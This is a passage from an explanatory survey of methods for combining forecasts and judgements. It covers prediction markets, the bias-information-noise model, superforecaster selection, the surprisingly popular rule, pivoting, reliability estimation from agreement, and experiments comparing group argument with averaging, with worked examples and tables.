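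The market therefore did worse earlier partly because of its design. In the fourth season, the difference between the computerised markets and the weighted team forecasts could have been due to chance (p = 0.13). Extremizing the superforecasters' market prices with a value from the previous season also lowered the prices' score from 0.173 to 0.161, close to the 0.156 for the weighted team forecasts. But market prices still don't contain everything that people know. *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) found that combining prices with people's stated probabilities was significantly more accurate than using prices alone.

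### Separating bias, information and noise

A forecaster can improve by finding more evidence, by correcting a consistent error or by becoming less erratic. Satopää and colleagues developed the Bias-Information-Noise (BIN) model to measure how much each of these contributes. They introduce it with a game in which people forecast the probability that two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads. Without any evidence, the right forecast is 25%.

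Suppose a forecaster sees the first toss. She should put the chance of two heads at 50% if it lands heads and 0% if it lands tails. Her forecast varies from game to game only because of relevant evidence, so the model counts this variation as information. If she wrongly believes that the coin has a 60% chance of landing heads, she says 60% or 0%. Her average forecast is then 30% instead of 25%, and the model counts this difference as bias.

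Now suppose that she sees the first toss but mistakes an unrelated toss for the second. She says 100% if both tosses she saw were heads and 0% otherwise. Her average forecast is still 25%, but it now varies partly for reasons that have nothing to do with the outcome. This is noise. The expected Brier scores show how much damage it does and how much of it averaging can repair:

| Forecast | Expected Brier score |
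|---|---|
| Always 25% | 0.188 |
| One person who sees the first toss | 0.125 |
| The same, but with the biased belief about the coin | 0.130 |
| One person who sees the first toss and is misled by an unrelated one | 0.250 |
| Average of a large crowd, each misled by a different unrelated toss | 0.125 |
| Average of a crowd in which half see the first toss and half see the second | 0.094 |

The noisy forecaster does worse than someone who ignores all the evidence. Averaging removes her noise because other people's unrelated tosses differ from hers, but it couldn't remove a bias that everyone shared. In the last row, the crowd's members together have enough evidence to be certain every time and score 0, but their average forecast is only 50% when both tosses land heads. A better pooling method could therefore extract more information from the same people.

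The full model applies this to real questions. As in the partial-information model, an event happens if the total of all the relevant evidence, Z*, is above zero. Z* follows a normal curve with a variance of 1, and its mean depends on how often such events happen. Each forecaster forms her own impression of the total, Z, which may contain errors. The model then defines:

bias = mean of Z − mean of Z*

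information = covariance of Z with Z*

noise = variance of Z − information

Information ranges from 0, for someone who knows nothing relevant, to 1 for someone who has all the evidence. Noise has no upper limit. The forecaster turns her impression into the probability

Φ(Z / √(1 − information))

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal curve that lies below a point. This is the correct probability for someone with no bias or noise, and the model assumes that every forecaster believes this describes her. If she knew how noisy she was, she would make her forecasts more cautious, and nobody could distinguish them from those of a noise-free person with less information.

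The researchers estimate the three quantities from many forecasts and outcomes, assuming that everyone in a group has the same expected levels. To explain a difference between two groups' scores, they change one quantity at a time from the first group's value to the second's. Each quantity's contribution depends on the order of the changes, so they average over all six orders. Game theorists use the same method, called the Shapley value, to divide a team's winnings among its members.

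The next table shows how much each change improved the Brier score 30 days before the outcome. The contributions are rounded estimates from the model, so they don't add up exactly to the differences between the actual scores.

| Change | Actual score | From less bias | From more information | From less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training people who work alone | 0.21 to 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
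| Putting trained people in teams | 0.19 to 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Replacing trained teams with superforecasters | 0.14 to 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The project designed its training to correct biases, but the training improved forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise. Superforecasters also owed their accuracy more to consistency than to unusual insight into the news. Satopää and colleagues estimate that eliminating noise would cut a typical group's Brier score by about half, while eliminating bias and supplying the missing information would each cut it by about a quarter.

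These results depend on a broad definition of noise. If someone's probabilities are too extreme, the model usually counts this as noise even if she makes the same mistake every time, because "bias" covers only forecasts that are too high or too low overall. Training that corrected overconfidence would therefore appear as noise reduction. Noise also includes whatever variation the model leaves unexplained, so it could contain patterns that the model fails to describe. The method still recovered the true values reasonably well on simulated data that broke some of its assumptions.

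### What pooling removes

In their later work on pooling methods, Satopää and colleagues treated each method's forecasts as those of a new forecaster and compared them with the individuals' forecasts. For untrained people working alone, 30 days before the outcome, the simple average had these effects on the Brier score:

| Effect of the simple average | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Less noise | improves by 0.07 |
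| More bias and less information | worsens by 0.02 |
| Total | improves by 0.05 |

The simple average therefore works almost entirely by reducing noise, but it loses part of this gain in two ways. Baron and colleagues explain that random errors near the ends of the scale pull the average towards 50%. Because change was rare, this pull worsened people's tendency to overestimate how likely it was. Averaging also loses information when people disagree because they have different evidence, as the coin-tossing crowd did.

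One simple remedy is to average the forecasts' positions on a normal curve instead of the probabilities. This kept nearly all the noise reduction without adding bias or losing much information. Removing the most extreme forecasts before averaging also reduced the bias, but an organiser with no past results has no principled way to decide how many to remove.

A more elaborate method, the regularized Bayesian aggregator, estimates how much of the disagreement among forecasters is noise. Informed, noise-free people can disagree only up to a point, so very large disagreements mean that some noise is present. The method weighs the possible combinations of noise and separate evidence, then usually moves the forecast away from a prior it assumes everyone shares. The researchers had no record of people's priors, so they used 50%. For untrained individuals, about half of the method's improvement came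 from reducing noise, and the rest from reducing bias and combining information. With five forecasters, it did about as well as converting the forecasts to positions on the normal curve and averaging those. It improved further with bigger crowds, whereas averages gained little as the crowd grew from five to 75.

Prediction markets produced the largest improvement of any method that didn't need past results. They reduced bias and combined information noticeably more than the Bayesian method did. Traders can profit by noticing what others have missed, so a market can use separate evidence in a way that a simple average can't. The evidence for markets is less extensive, because the researchers could use only two markets from the second season, and the estimates varied a lot from day to day.

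When past outcomes were available, correcting the average for systematic errors worked about as well as more complicated combinations that also gave more weight to recent forecasts and accurate people. The correction could make the average more or less extreme, and could shift it up or down to offset the overestimation of change. The researchers estimated the correction for each event from all the other events, including later ones. This may slightly overstate the method's accuracy, because an organiser can learn only from events that have already happened.

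The best method also depended on how far away the outcome was. Two months before, few people had useful evidence that others lacked, so correcting bias helped more than combining information. Closer to the outcome, attentive forecasters picked up different news, so combining their information became more valuable.

Thirty days before the outcome, no method was significantly better than simple averaging for superforecasters. Superforecasters had less bias and noise to correct, and their teams had already shared much of their information. In mixed crowds of ten where nearly everyone came from the same team, the Bayesian method did worse than averaging positions on the normal curve, because it treated some of the teammates' noise as separate evidence. Beating a simple average is therefore easiest when the forecasters are unskilled and work alone.

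### Crowds against the best forecasters

A typical superforecaster scored 0.08, while the simple average of forecasts from untrained people working alone scored roughly 0.15. These figures come from somewhat different sets of questions, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. So a single person chosen for past accuracy can forecast much better than an ordinary crowd. But the superforecasters weren't really working alone, since they could read their teammates' arguments and forecasts before making their own.

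Pooling the forecasts of a few selected people may be better than relying on either the single best forecaster or the whole crowd. The formula for correlated errors shows why. Suppose ordinary forecasters each have an error variance of 1, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. The average of 100 such forecasters has an error variance of about 0.31. The average of five people with half the individual error variance and the same correlation has a variance of 0.22. But if the five think so alike that their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the variance of their average rises to 0.34, which is worse than the large crowd's.

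In the fourth season, Atanasov and colleagues found that a small group of superforecasters could beat a much larger crowd of ordinary forecasters. They repeatedly picked two elite teams, with 24 to 28 people in total, and took a simple average of their forecasts. The average score was 0.176 (lower is better), compared with 0.228 for the simple average of 430 ordinary forecasters. All ten pairs they tried also beat the ordinary crowd's weighted and extremized forecast.

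The superforecasters' advantage came entirely from discrimination. The two crowds' weighted forecasts were almost equally well calibrated, with errors of 0.009 for the superforecasters and 0.008 for the ordinary crowd, but the superforecasters scored 0.44 on discrimination and the ordinary crowd scored 0.37. Recalibrating the ordinary crowd's probabilities therefore couldn't have closed the gap. Atanasov and colleagues also cite Mannes and colleagues (2014) and Goldstein and colleagues (2014), who found that small crowds with good records tended to beat larger, less selective ones.

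Members of a rival team reached a similar view. After the tournament's second year began, the economist Robin Hanson wrote in *Wanted* that most of the value in his team's system came from a few dozen of its thousands of participants. Those few dozen weren't necessarily the people he would have chosen from their CVs.

### Luck in choosing the best

Anyone who chooses forecasters by their past scores will choose some who were lucky. Their luck usually won't last, so their results should move back towards the average (regression to the mean). Atanasov and colleagues measured how closely ordinary forecasters' rankings in one season matched those in the next. The correlation was 0.38 for people who stated probabilities and 0.20 for market traders, whose earnings could depend heavily on one large bet.

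If scores followed a normal curve, the best 2% of forecasters would average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.38 between seasons, they should average about 0.9 above it the next season. This probably exaggerates the decline, because the correlation was calculated without the people who became superforecasters, and excluding the most accurate people tends to weaken a correlation.

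Mellers and colleagues (2015) report in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* that superforecasters didn't show the expected decline in either of two consecutive years. This is good evidence that selecting them and putting them together worked. It doesn't prove that luck played little part in their selection, because joining an elite team could have improved their forecasts enough to offset the decline. To separate these effects, the project would have needed to leave a random half of the top forecasters in their old teams.

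The skill carried over between methods. New superforecasters who had qualified through the markets later stated probabilities about as accurately as those who had qualified by stating probabilities. Markets rank ordinary traders less reliably, but their best traders seem to be good forecasters too.

Competing for a place in the top 2% can also tempt people to exaggerate, even under a proper score. Suppose someone believes an event has a 5% chance and reports 0.5%. She will probably gain slightly, because the event is unlikely to happen, but her expected Brier score worsens from 0.0475 to 0.0495. She may accept that if she cares only about ranking high. Satopää and colleagues suspect that this happened in the last ten days of questions, when superforecasters' forecasts became slightly too low overall. Of the events to which they gave less than 5% on average five days before the outcome, 1%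 happened, which doesn't by itself show overconfidence.

Finding the best forecasters also takes a lot of work. The project tested thousands of people on hundreds of questions over several years, which an organiser with one urgent question can't do. Comparing the final crowds by size leaves out this work.

### Crowds that answer related questions

A crowd can also forecast several connected questions instead of one. Hanson's team, DAGGRE, tried to improve accuracy by splitting the tournament's questions into related ones, though his account gives no figures for the gain from splitting alone. Organisers have since combined pooling and splitting, some to make a forecast more accurate and others to learn which smaller questions are worth asking.

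In 2013, Karvetski and colleagues proposed improving accuracy by giving more weight to people whose answers to related questions obeyed the rules of probability. The method needs no record of past forecasts, so an organiser can use it with a new crowd.

Suppose Ana says the tram line has a 70% chance of reaching its target and, when asked separately, a 30% chance of missing it. Ben says 70% and 60%, which add up to 130%. The smallest correction that brings his total to 100% takes 15 points from each answer, giving 55% and 45%. If the organiser also gives Ben half of Ana's weight because his answers needed correcting, their pooled forecast of the line reaching its target is 65%. A simple average of their original answers gives 70%.

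Karvetski and colleagues found that coherence weighting was more accurate than a simple average. Consistent answers can show that someone is careful with probabilities, but someone who always answers 99% to a question and 1% to its opposite is consistent but usually wrong. Part of the benefit may come from averaging each person's own answers. For example, Ben's corrected 55% is the average of his direct answer of 70% and the 40% implied by his answer to the opposite question. A test of the weights alone would correct everyone's answers and then compare weighted and unweighted averages.

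The Forecasting Research Institute uses conditional trees to choose informative questions. People start with a distant outcome and look for earlier events that would change their forecast of it. They then estimate how likely each event is and forecast the outcome both if the event happens and if it doesn't.

Suppose a forecaster gives the tram line a 50% chance of reaching its target. She thinks the city is equally likely to introduce a driving charge or not, and its decision would move her forecast to 60% or 40%, so the average squared change is 0.01. She also thinks there is a 20% chance of a construction delay. A delay would lower her forecast to 20%, and no delay would raise it to 57.5%, so the average squared change is 0.0225. If she is calibrated, learning the answer to either question would lower her expected Brier score by that question's average squared change, so the question about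 a delay is more useful.

This calculation relies on people's own estimates of how they would change their minds, so it can identify a question that matters to them even if they are wrong about how it relates to the final outcome. Checking whether a tree improves accuracy is especially hard when that outcome is decades away.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022) describes a related way to choose questions for decision-makers. The organiser begins with a broad issue, such as the future of public transport in a city, and lists the main forces that shape it. She may divide these further before choosing signals, which are specific events or measurements that a crowd can forecast. For public transport, the forces might include the city's budget and people's working habits, and a signal might be whether the average commuter travels to an office at least three days a week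 by next year.

After the crowd has answered, analysts and subject experts work out what the forecasts mean for the original issue and present the result as a report, dashboard or index. The RAND team offers this as a way to make forecasts relevant and useful, but reports no test of whether the combined result is more accurate than a direct forecast.

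## Statistical methods for crowds in which most people are wrong

Averaging can't remove a mistake that most people share. Many people believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, when it is Harrisburg. If two-thirds of a crowd make this mistake, a majority vote gives the wrong answer, and extremizing the average would move it further from the truth.

When most people are wrong, some of the minority may still know the right answer. There are several statistical methods for finding these people, or for correcting the shared mistake, without an answer key. The votes alone aren't enough, because a correct majority and a mistaken one can produce the same votes. Each method therefore needs more information from the respondents or an assumption about how their mistakes arise.

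### Two questions with the same votes

McCoy (2018), in *Extracting more wisdom from the crowd*, uses simplified versions of two questions to demonstrate the problem: whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. People answer yes or no and say how likely they are to be right. On both questions, 67% say yes with 67% confidence and the rest say no with 83% confidence, even though the correct answer is no for Philadelphia and yes for Columbia.

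What differs is how people would vote in each case if the city were the capital and if it were not:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say yes if the city is the capital | 95% | 67% |
| Share who say yes if it is not | 67% | 17% |

Philadelphia is large and famous, so almost everyone would say yes if it were the capital, and two-thirds say yes even though it isn't. Few people would say yes to Columbia unless it were the capital. A 67% yes vote is therefore lower than we would expect if Philadelphia were the capital, and higher than we would expect if Columbia were not. But an organiser who sees only the votes can't tell which case she is in.

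In the example, knowing people's confidence doesn't help, even though everyone has calculated it correctly from what they know. McCoy proves more generally that any pattern of votes and confidence levels could arise whichever answer is right. So no formula that uses only votes and confidence levels can always find the right answer, even with an unlimited number of perfectly rational respondents.

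### Asking people to predict each other's answers

In 2017, Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed asking each respondent for a meta-prediction, an estimate of how the others will answer. Their "surprisingly popular" rule picks the answer that is more common than people predicted.

In the Philadelphia example, someone who says yes thinks there is a two-thirds chance that 95% of people will agree with her and a one-third chance that 67% will, so she predicts 86%. Someone who says no gives the lower figure more weight and predicts that 71% will say yes. The average prediction is 81%. Since only 67% say yes, "no" is more popular than people predicted, and the rule picks it. For Columbia, the average prediction is 42%, so a 67% yes vote is higher than predicted and the rule picks "yes".

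*Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games* (Lee, Danileiko and Vi, 2018) shows the same pattern in real answers, using the 2017 data for the question of whether Seattle is the capital of Washington. Although 68% of people said yes, people predicted on average that 89% would, so the rule correctly picked "no". Many of those who said no expected fewer than 10% of the others to agree with them. They knew that the capital was Olympia and that most people would get it wrong, but an ordinary vote gives them no way to express what they know about other people's answers.

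McCoy proves that with two possible answers the rule always picks the right one, under strong assumptions. The crowd must be unlimited in size, and everyone must reason correctly and know how people would vote if each answer were true. For a given right answer, one person's evidence must be unrelated to another's. Some people must also vote for the wrong answer. The proof relies on an answer getting more votes when it is true than when it is false. People are unsure whether it is true, so they predict a number of votes between the two. On average, they therefore predict too few votes for the right answer.

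The rule still works if people skip the exact calculations and simply predict the vote they would expect if their own answer were right. If everyone predicts an even split, the rule gives the same result as a majority vote. But it can fail if the people who know the truth assume that everyone else knows it too. In the Philadelphia example, suppose those who say no predict that only 10% of people will say yes. The average predicted yes vote then falls to 60%, below the actual 67%, and the rule wrongly picks Philadelphia.

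A surprising level of agreement can also come from a shared delusion. McCoy imagines a secret sect whose leader has told its members that the world will end tomorrow. Nobody outside the sect expects anyone to give this answer in a survey, so it is more popular than people predicted. Respondents could also cheat by predicting few votes for the answer they want to win. McCoy suggests discouraging this with payments that reward honest answers and predictions.

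### Tests on facts and expert judgements

McCoy reports tests on 490 items. Three groups from MIT and Princeton judged statements about the capitals of the 50 states, and an online group answered 80 trivia questions. Dermatologists classified 80 skin lesions as benign or malignant. Art professionals and laypeople separately estimated the prices of 90 artworks. Across all the items, the surprisingly popular rule made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 210 items for which people also stated their confidence, it made 21% fewer errors than votes weighted by confidence.

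The rule was most useful for state capitals, where it made 48% fewer errors than the majority. The majority got some of the same states wrong in all three groups, whereas the rule got different states wrong in each group. We would expect this if the rule had removed shared misconceptions and left mostly random errors.

People valued the artworks too cautiously because they knew that most art is cheap, and they hesitated to say that an unfamiliar piece was worth more than $30,000. When a work had actually sold for $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of valuing it above $30,000, but a majority did so only 10% of the time. In effect, the rule lowered the share of votes needed for a high valuation from 50% to about 25%, which removed the bias.

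The improvement on trivia was only 14%. Predictions were within 10 points of an even split for 81% of these questions, so the rule rarely overruled the majority. The researchers had also chosen the questions so that the majority had been wrong on about half of them in earlier trials. This makes sense for testing a method that corrects majorities, but an organiser with ordinary questions can expect fewer mistakes to correct.

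### Correcting probabilities for shared evidence

The surprisingly popular rule picks an answer but gives no probability. Asa Palley and Jack Soll developed a method called pivoting, which uses meta-predictions to correct an average forecast for the extra weight it gives to evidence everyone has seen.

Suppose a coin lands heads 40% of the time, but nobody knows this. Five people all see the same ten tosses, which include six heads. Each person also sees ten tosses of her own, and these include two, three, four, five and six heads respectively. Each forecasts the share of heads in the 20 tosses she has seen, so the forecasts are 40%, 45%, 50%, 55% and 60%. The private tosses average 40% heads, which is correct, but the average forecast is 50% because the shared tosses affect every forecast.

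Now ask each person to estimate the others' average forecast. The person who said 45% expects the others' private tosses to average 45% heads. She knows that the shared tosses had 60%, so she estimates 52.5%. The average of all five estimates is 55%, which is closer to the shared evidence than the average forecast is. The simplest version, minimal pivoting, moves the forecast by the same distance in the opposite direction:

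corrected forecast = 2 × average forecast − average meta-prediction = 2 × 50% − 55% = 45%

This removes half the error because people gave half the weight to their private evidence. If the organiser knew this weight, she could divide the 5-point gap by it and move the forecast 10 points, to the correct 40%. She usually doesn't know it, so minimal pivoting is a cautious compromise.

Peker (2022), in *Extracting the collective wisdom in probabilistic judgments*, instead counts how many forecasts and how many meta-predictions are above the average forecast. If shared evidence hasn't distorted the average, the two counts should match. In the coin example, only two of the five forecasts are above the average of 50%, but four of the five meta-predictions are, so the average is probably too high. Since 80% of the meta-predictions are above the average, Peker's method chooses the forecast a fifth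 of the way up from the bottom. Here that is the lowest forecast, 40%, which is correct.

Peker tested his method on Palley and Soll's data for 48 biased coins, with more than 100 people forecasting each one. It reduced the error by roughly 30% to 50% compared with the average or the median. In large groups, its typical advantage over minimal pivoting was about 7%, small enough to be due to chance. But these experiments gave people shared and private evidence almost exactly as the theory assumes. On questions about state capitals and basic science, the method clearly beat the average when people disagreed a lot, and made less difference when they mostly agreed.

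Because Peker's method always chooses a forecast that somebody made, it can't help much when nearly everyone gives the same wrong number. Pivoting can produce a number outside the range of the forecasts, but sometimes that number is an impossible probability. If the average forecast is 90% and the average meta-prediction is 75%, pivoting gives 105%.

### Estimating reliability from agreement

If the same people answer many questions, an organiser can estimate each person's reliability from how often they agree with each other. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed how to estimate doctors' error rates when several doctors have assessed the same patients and nobody knows the correct assessments. Their method starts with rough guesses at the answers, such as the majority's answers. It uses these guesses to estimate each person's reliability, uses those estimates to improve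 the guesses, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing much.

A simple case shows why this is possible. Suppose three sources answer a long list of yes-or-no questions. A is right 90% of the time, B 80% and C 70%, and their errors are independent. The organiser doesn't know this, but she can see that A and B agree on 74% of the questions, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. Doubling each of these rates and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. A's accuracy is then

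(1 + √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24)) / 2 = 90%

Weighting people by their reliability allows a minority answer to win. On a yes-or-no question, a source that is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1 and should outweigh two independent sources that are each right 70% of the time, whose combined odds are only about 5.4 to 1. But the three sources would agree with each other equally often if they were right only 10%, 30% and 30% of the time, so an organiser who estimates reliability from agreement has to assume that the sources generally do better than chance.

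The method fails when sources copy each other. Suppose B is right 70% of the time and C copies every answer from B. B and C then always agree, and A agrees with each of them on 66% of the questions. The same calculation now gives B and C an accuracy of 100% and A, the best source, only 66%. A shared misconception can have the same effect, even if nobody copies.

Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, tested a more recent method of this type on the three groups that had judged state capitals. On the 0-to-2 Brier scale, where 0 is perfect, it scored 0.04 and 0.00 in the two groups where the majority was right on about three-quarters of the questions. In the third group, which most needed correcting because the majority was right on only 58%, it scored 0.60, worse than the 0.50 for always saying 50%.

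Wang and colleagues propose using agreement more cautiously, only to choose whose forecasts to average. They score people using peer prediction, a family of methods for rewarding honest answers when nobody can check them. One version scores each person against an estimate of the outcome derived from everyone's forecasts. Another measures how strongly one person's forecasts are related to another's across many questions. Neither version requires meta-predictions. The organiser then averages the forecasts of the top-scoring 10% of people, or of the top ten if that is more.

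Across 14 sets of questions, this method had a mean Brier score of 0.22 to 0.23, depending on the version, compared with 0.29 for the simple average. The method still assumes that people's errors are independent once the outcome is fixed. Wang and colleagues advise caution when forecasters have talked to each other, or when they are computer models trained on similar data.

### Results on real forecasts

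Seven of the 14 sets came from forecasting tournaments, four from the Good Judgment Project and three from IARPA's later Hybrid Forecasting Competition. The other seven were the ones McCoy describes. Averaging the scores within each type of question shows that the best method depends heavily on how often the crowd is right. The rows for selected people use the version of peer scoring with the best overall result.

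| Method | Good Judgment Project | Hybrid Forecasting Competition | State capitals | Trivia, skin lesions and art |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Extremized log-odds average | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Answers inferred from agreement | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Minimal pivoting | not tested | not tested | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Simple average of selected people | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
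| Extremized log-odds average of selected people | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.50 |

On the Good Judgment Project's questions, selecting people by their peer scores gave half the simple average's score (lower is better), but extremizing everyone's forecasts did about as well. Extremizing was the best method in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, where it was harder to tell who was reliable because people answered fewer questions. On the state capital questions, extremizing made a mistaken crowd more confident, while selection again halved the score. Minimal pivoting helped on the state capital questions but did worse than the simple average on trivia, skin lesions and art combined.

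The majority was right on 86% to 96% of the tournaments' yes-or-no questions, compared with 58% to 76% in the sets that McCoy describes. A method that overrules majorities therefore has few mistakes to correct in the tournaments. Suppose a method reverses 60% of mistaken majorities but also 10% of correct ones. If the majority is wrong on 40 of 100 questions, the method corrects 24 answers and spoils 6. If the majority is wrong on only 8, the method corrects about 5 and spoils about 9.

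Lee and colleagues tested the surprisingly popular rule on future events by predicting all 256 regular-season NFL games in 2017–18. Each week they paid 100 people online to pick the winners, state their confidence and estimate how many others would agree. The main analysis used only those who called themselves "extremely knowledgeable", about 18 people a week. The researchers chose this group after looking at the data, and the rule did much worse when they included everyone.

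Lee, Danileiko and Vi first reported that the rule had predicted 174 games correctly, more than any alternative. After another researcher alerted them to errors in the analysis, they reduced the figure to 170 in *Corrigendum for "Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method"*. With ties counted as half, the majority of the same participants got 172.5 right, as did the majority of 94 media experts. A statistical rating of the teams got 164.5. The rule therefore did about as well as a simple vote, and asking the extra question did not improve accuracy.

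The rule can easily go wrong, as it did for a game between the Cleveland Browns and the Pittsburgh Steelers. Only 22% of participants picked the Browns to win, but the average prediction of that share was 20%, so the rule picked the Browns, who lost. In a group of 18, each person accounts for more than 5 percentage points, so a 2-point difference could easily be due to chance. Participants' estimates of how many others would agree with them also had only about a 0.3 correlation with the actual numbers.

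The rule suits general knowledge better than forecasting because the truth about a fact affects how people vote. Some people have learned that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania, and they vote differently from how they would if the capital were Philadelphia. Nobody has seen the result of next Sunday's game, so if everyone relies on the same public information about the teams, the votes will be the same whether the favourite wins or loses. Any difference between the actual and predicted votes is then noise. The majority was wrong on about a third of the football games, but often because of luck rather than because a minority knew better.

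The rule could still help with a forecast if a minority had important evidence and knew that most people lacked it. For example, a few engineers might have seen a problem with the tram line's tunnels. McCoy suggests asking whether an event is more likely than not "given current evidence", instead of whether it will happen. The crowd might collectively know the answer to that question, but even if the rule gives the right answer about the evidence, the event could turn out the other way.

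## Experiments that compare argument with averaging

A simple average gives a proof and a guess the same weight. Suppose five people estimate how many passengers the tram line will carry. Four have skimmed the city's proposal. The fifth has checked its sources and found that the planners counted passengers twice if they changed trams. Her estimate gets only a fifth of the weight, although the other four would probably abandon theirs if they heard what she had found. Someone who reasons from first principles and checks each source should therefore be more accurate than an average, and a group should do better by listening to her than by averaging her answer with the others.

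If this intuition is right, argument should help most where people can recognise a correct argument once they hear it. Otherwise, they may follow whoever sounds most certain, and averaging may be safer.

### Puzzles with provable answers

Psychologists say that "truth wins" when a group adopts the right answer as soon as a single member understands the problem. Patrick Laughlin, who ran many of the early experiments, pointed out that this member needs the ability, motivation and time to show the others why she is right.

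Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, tested this with a short puzzle. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't, and if she is unmarried, Paul is looking at her. Most people reply that they can't tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

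Swiss students tried the puzzle alone and then in groups of three to five. French ten-year-olds did the same with arithmetic problems. The researchers counted an answer as right only if the person could justify it. The table also includes a result they cite from earlier work on the Wason selection task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule.

| Problem | Right alone | Right after discussion |
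|---|---|---|
| Married people (students) | 22% | 63% |
| Arithmetic problem A (children) | 7% | 31% |
| Arithmetic problem B (children) | 13% | 61% |
| Stamp trading (children) | 25% | 56% |
| Wason selection task (adults) | 10–20% | 70–80% |

Most people don't expect gains this large. In *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, Mercier, Trouche and colleagues asked people about the Wason task and found that even specialists underestimated how much discussion helps.

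On the puzzle about married people, a majority vote would have been right in at most six of the 22 groups, compared with 14 for discussion. In 11 groups, at least one student had solved the puzzle alone, and all 11 ended up with the right answer. In five of them, a single student convinced others who had all given the same wrong answer, so a majority vote would have been wrong. Three more groups found the right answer although none of their members had it beforehand. The perfect record of the 11 groups depends partly on Trouche and colleagues' decision to exclude one group that had overruled a correct member. They excluded it because its members had argued that a widower might be neither married nor unmarried.

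In four of the 11 groups, the most confident member had the wrong answer, so confidence alone seems unlikely to explain why people accepted the right one. In another experiment, Trouche and colleagues removed tone of voice by giving people a single printed argument from an earlier participant. People with a wrong answer switched to the right one in 18 of 40 cases, while people with the right answer switched in none of 35. The researchers also reworded the puzzle about married people so that the winning argument no longer worked. Of 26 people who had solved the new version, only one changed her answer after reading the old argument.

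In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found that a correct but counterintuitive answer spread through large groups when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

A tougher test compares a group with the best of the same number of people working alone. In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems*, Laughlin and colleagues asked students to work out a code that matched ten letters to ten numbers. Groups of three, four or five needed fewer attempts than the best of as many individuals, and groups of four or five did no better than groups of three. Groups did less well in an earlier experiment on discovering a hidden rule. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead (1991) found that groups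 of four matched the best of four individuals at avoiding implausible rules, but only the second best at finding the correct one.

On some problems, a correct member is also less likely to persuade the group. In the children's stamp-trading problem, only 8 of the 13 groups with a correct member adopted that member's answer, and confident children often prevailed when they were wrong. Trouche and colleagues also mention problems that require people to combine a base rate with evidence about a particular case. Stanovich and West found in 1999 that arguments for the standard answer to these problems were no more persuasive than arguments against it. Trouche and colleagues don't find this surprising, because experts have disagreed about some of the answers too. This exception is worrying because forecasters routinely have to combine these two kinds of information.

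### Estimates that nobody can prove

When people discuss the height of the Eiffel Tower, probably none of them can prove their answer, so the discussion might do more harm than good by making their errors more alike.

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) describes a test of a mild form of influence on 144 students in Zurich. In groups of 12, the students estimated quantities such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006, answering each question five times. Between attempts, some saw the group's average, some saw everyone's estimates, and some saw neither. They couldn't talk, and the researchers paid them for accuracy. When students saw the average or everyone's estimates, their own estimates moved closer together, but the group's combined estimate didn't become significantly more accurate.

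Despite the paper's title, the combined estimate didn't get worse either. If anything, its error fell slightly. Lorenz and colleagues also worried that a decision-maker could easily mistake the group's agreement for knowledge. Once the estimates had converged, the truth more often lay near the edge of their range or outside it, and the students had become more confident.

Individuals can improve while the crowd does not, because moving guesses closer together reduces the average individual squared error even if their mean stays the same. Suppose the true value is 50 and two people guess 60 and 80. Their squared errors average 500, and their mean of 70 has a squared error of 400. If both then change their guess to 70, the average individual error falls to 400, but the error of the mean is still 400. An organiser could have got the same result by averaging their original guesses.

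This makes it hard to interpret a reply to the Zurich experiment. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, let groups of eight to ten students see each other's estimates and discuss them online for 90 seconds. The students' second estimates were significantly more accurate on 75% of the questions, whereas students who worked alone didn't improve on any. But these results concern individual errors, which would often fall if everyone simply moved towards the group's median. In the researchers' model, students revise their estimates in this way.

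In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) also measured the crowd's error. At an event in Buenos Aires, 5,180 people wrote down answers to eight general-knowledge questions. They then formed groups of five and discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone. The main analysis used the 280 groups with complete answers, or 1,400 people.

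The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 first estimates. On questions that people hadn't discussed, averaging their second answers instead of their first reduced the error by less than 3%, so a second attempt alone doesn't explain the improvement.

But one group's agreed answer was no better than the average of five first estimates, and two groups' answers were no better than the average of ten. The advantage appeared only when the researchers averaged the answers of several groups. Navajas and colleagues found that discussion made the groups' answers less biased but also made them vary more from group to group.

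An invented example shows how these changes could produce the result. Suppose the average first estimate is too high by 10, however many people the organiser asks. The mean of five people also has a random error with a variance of 25, so its expected squared error is 10² + 25 = 125. Discussion halves the bias to 5 but raises the variance of a group's answer to 100:

| What the organiser uses | Expected squared error |
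|---|---|
| Average of five first estimates | 100 + 25 = 125 |
| One group's agreed answer | 25 + 100 = 125 |
| Average of an unlimited number of first estimates | 100 |
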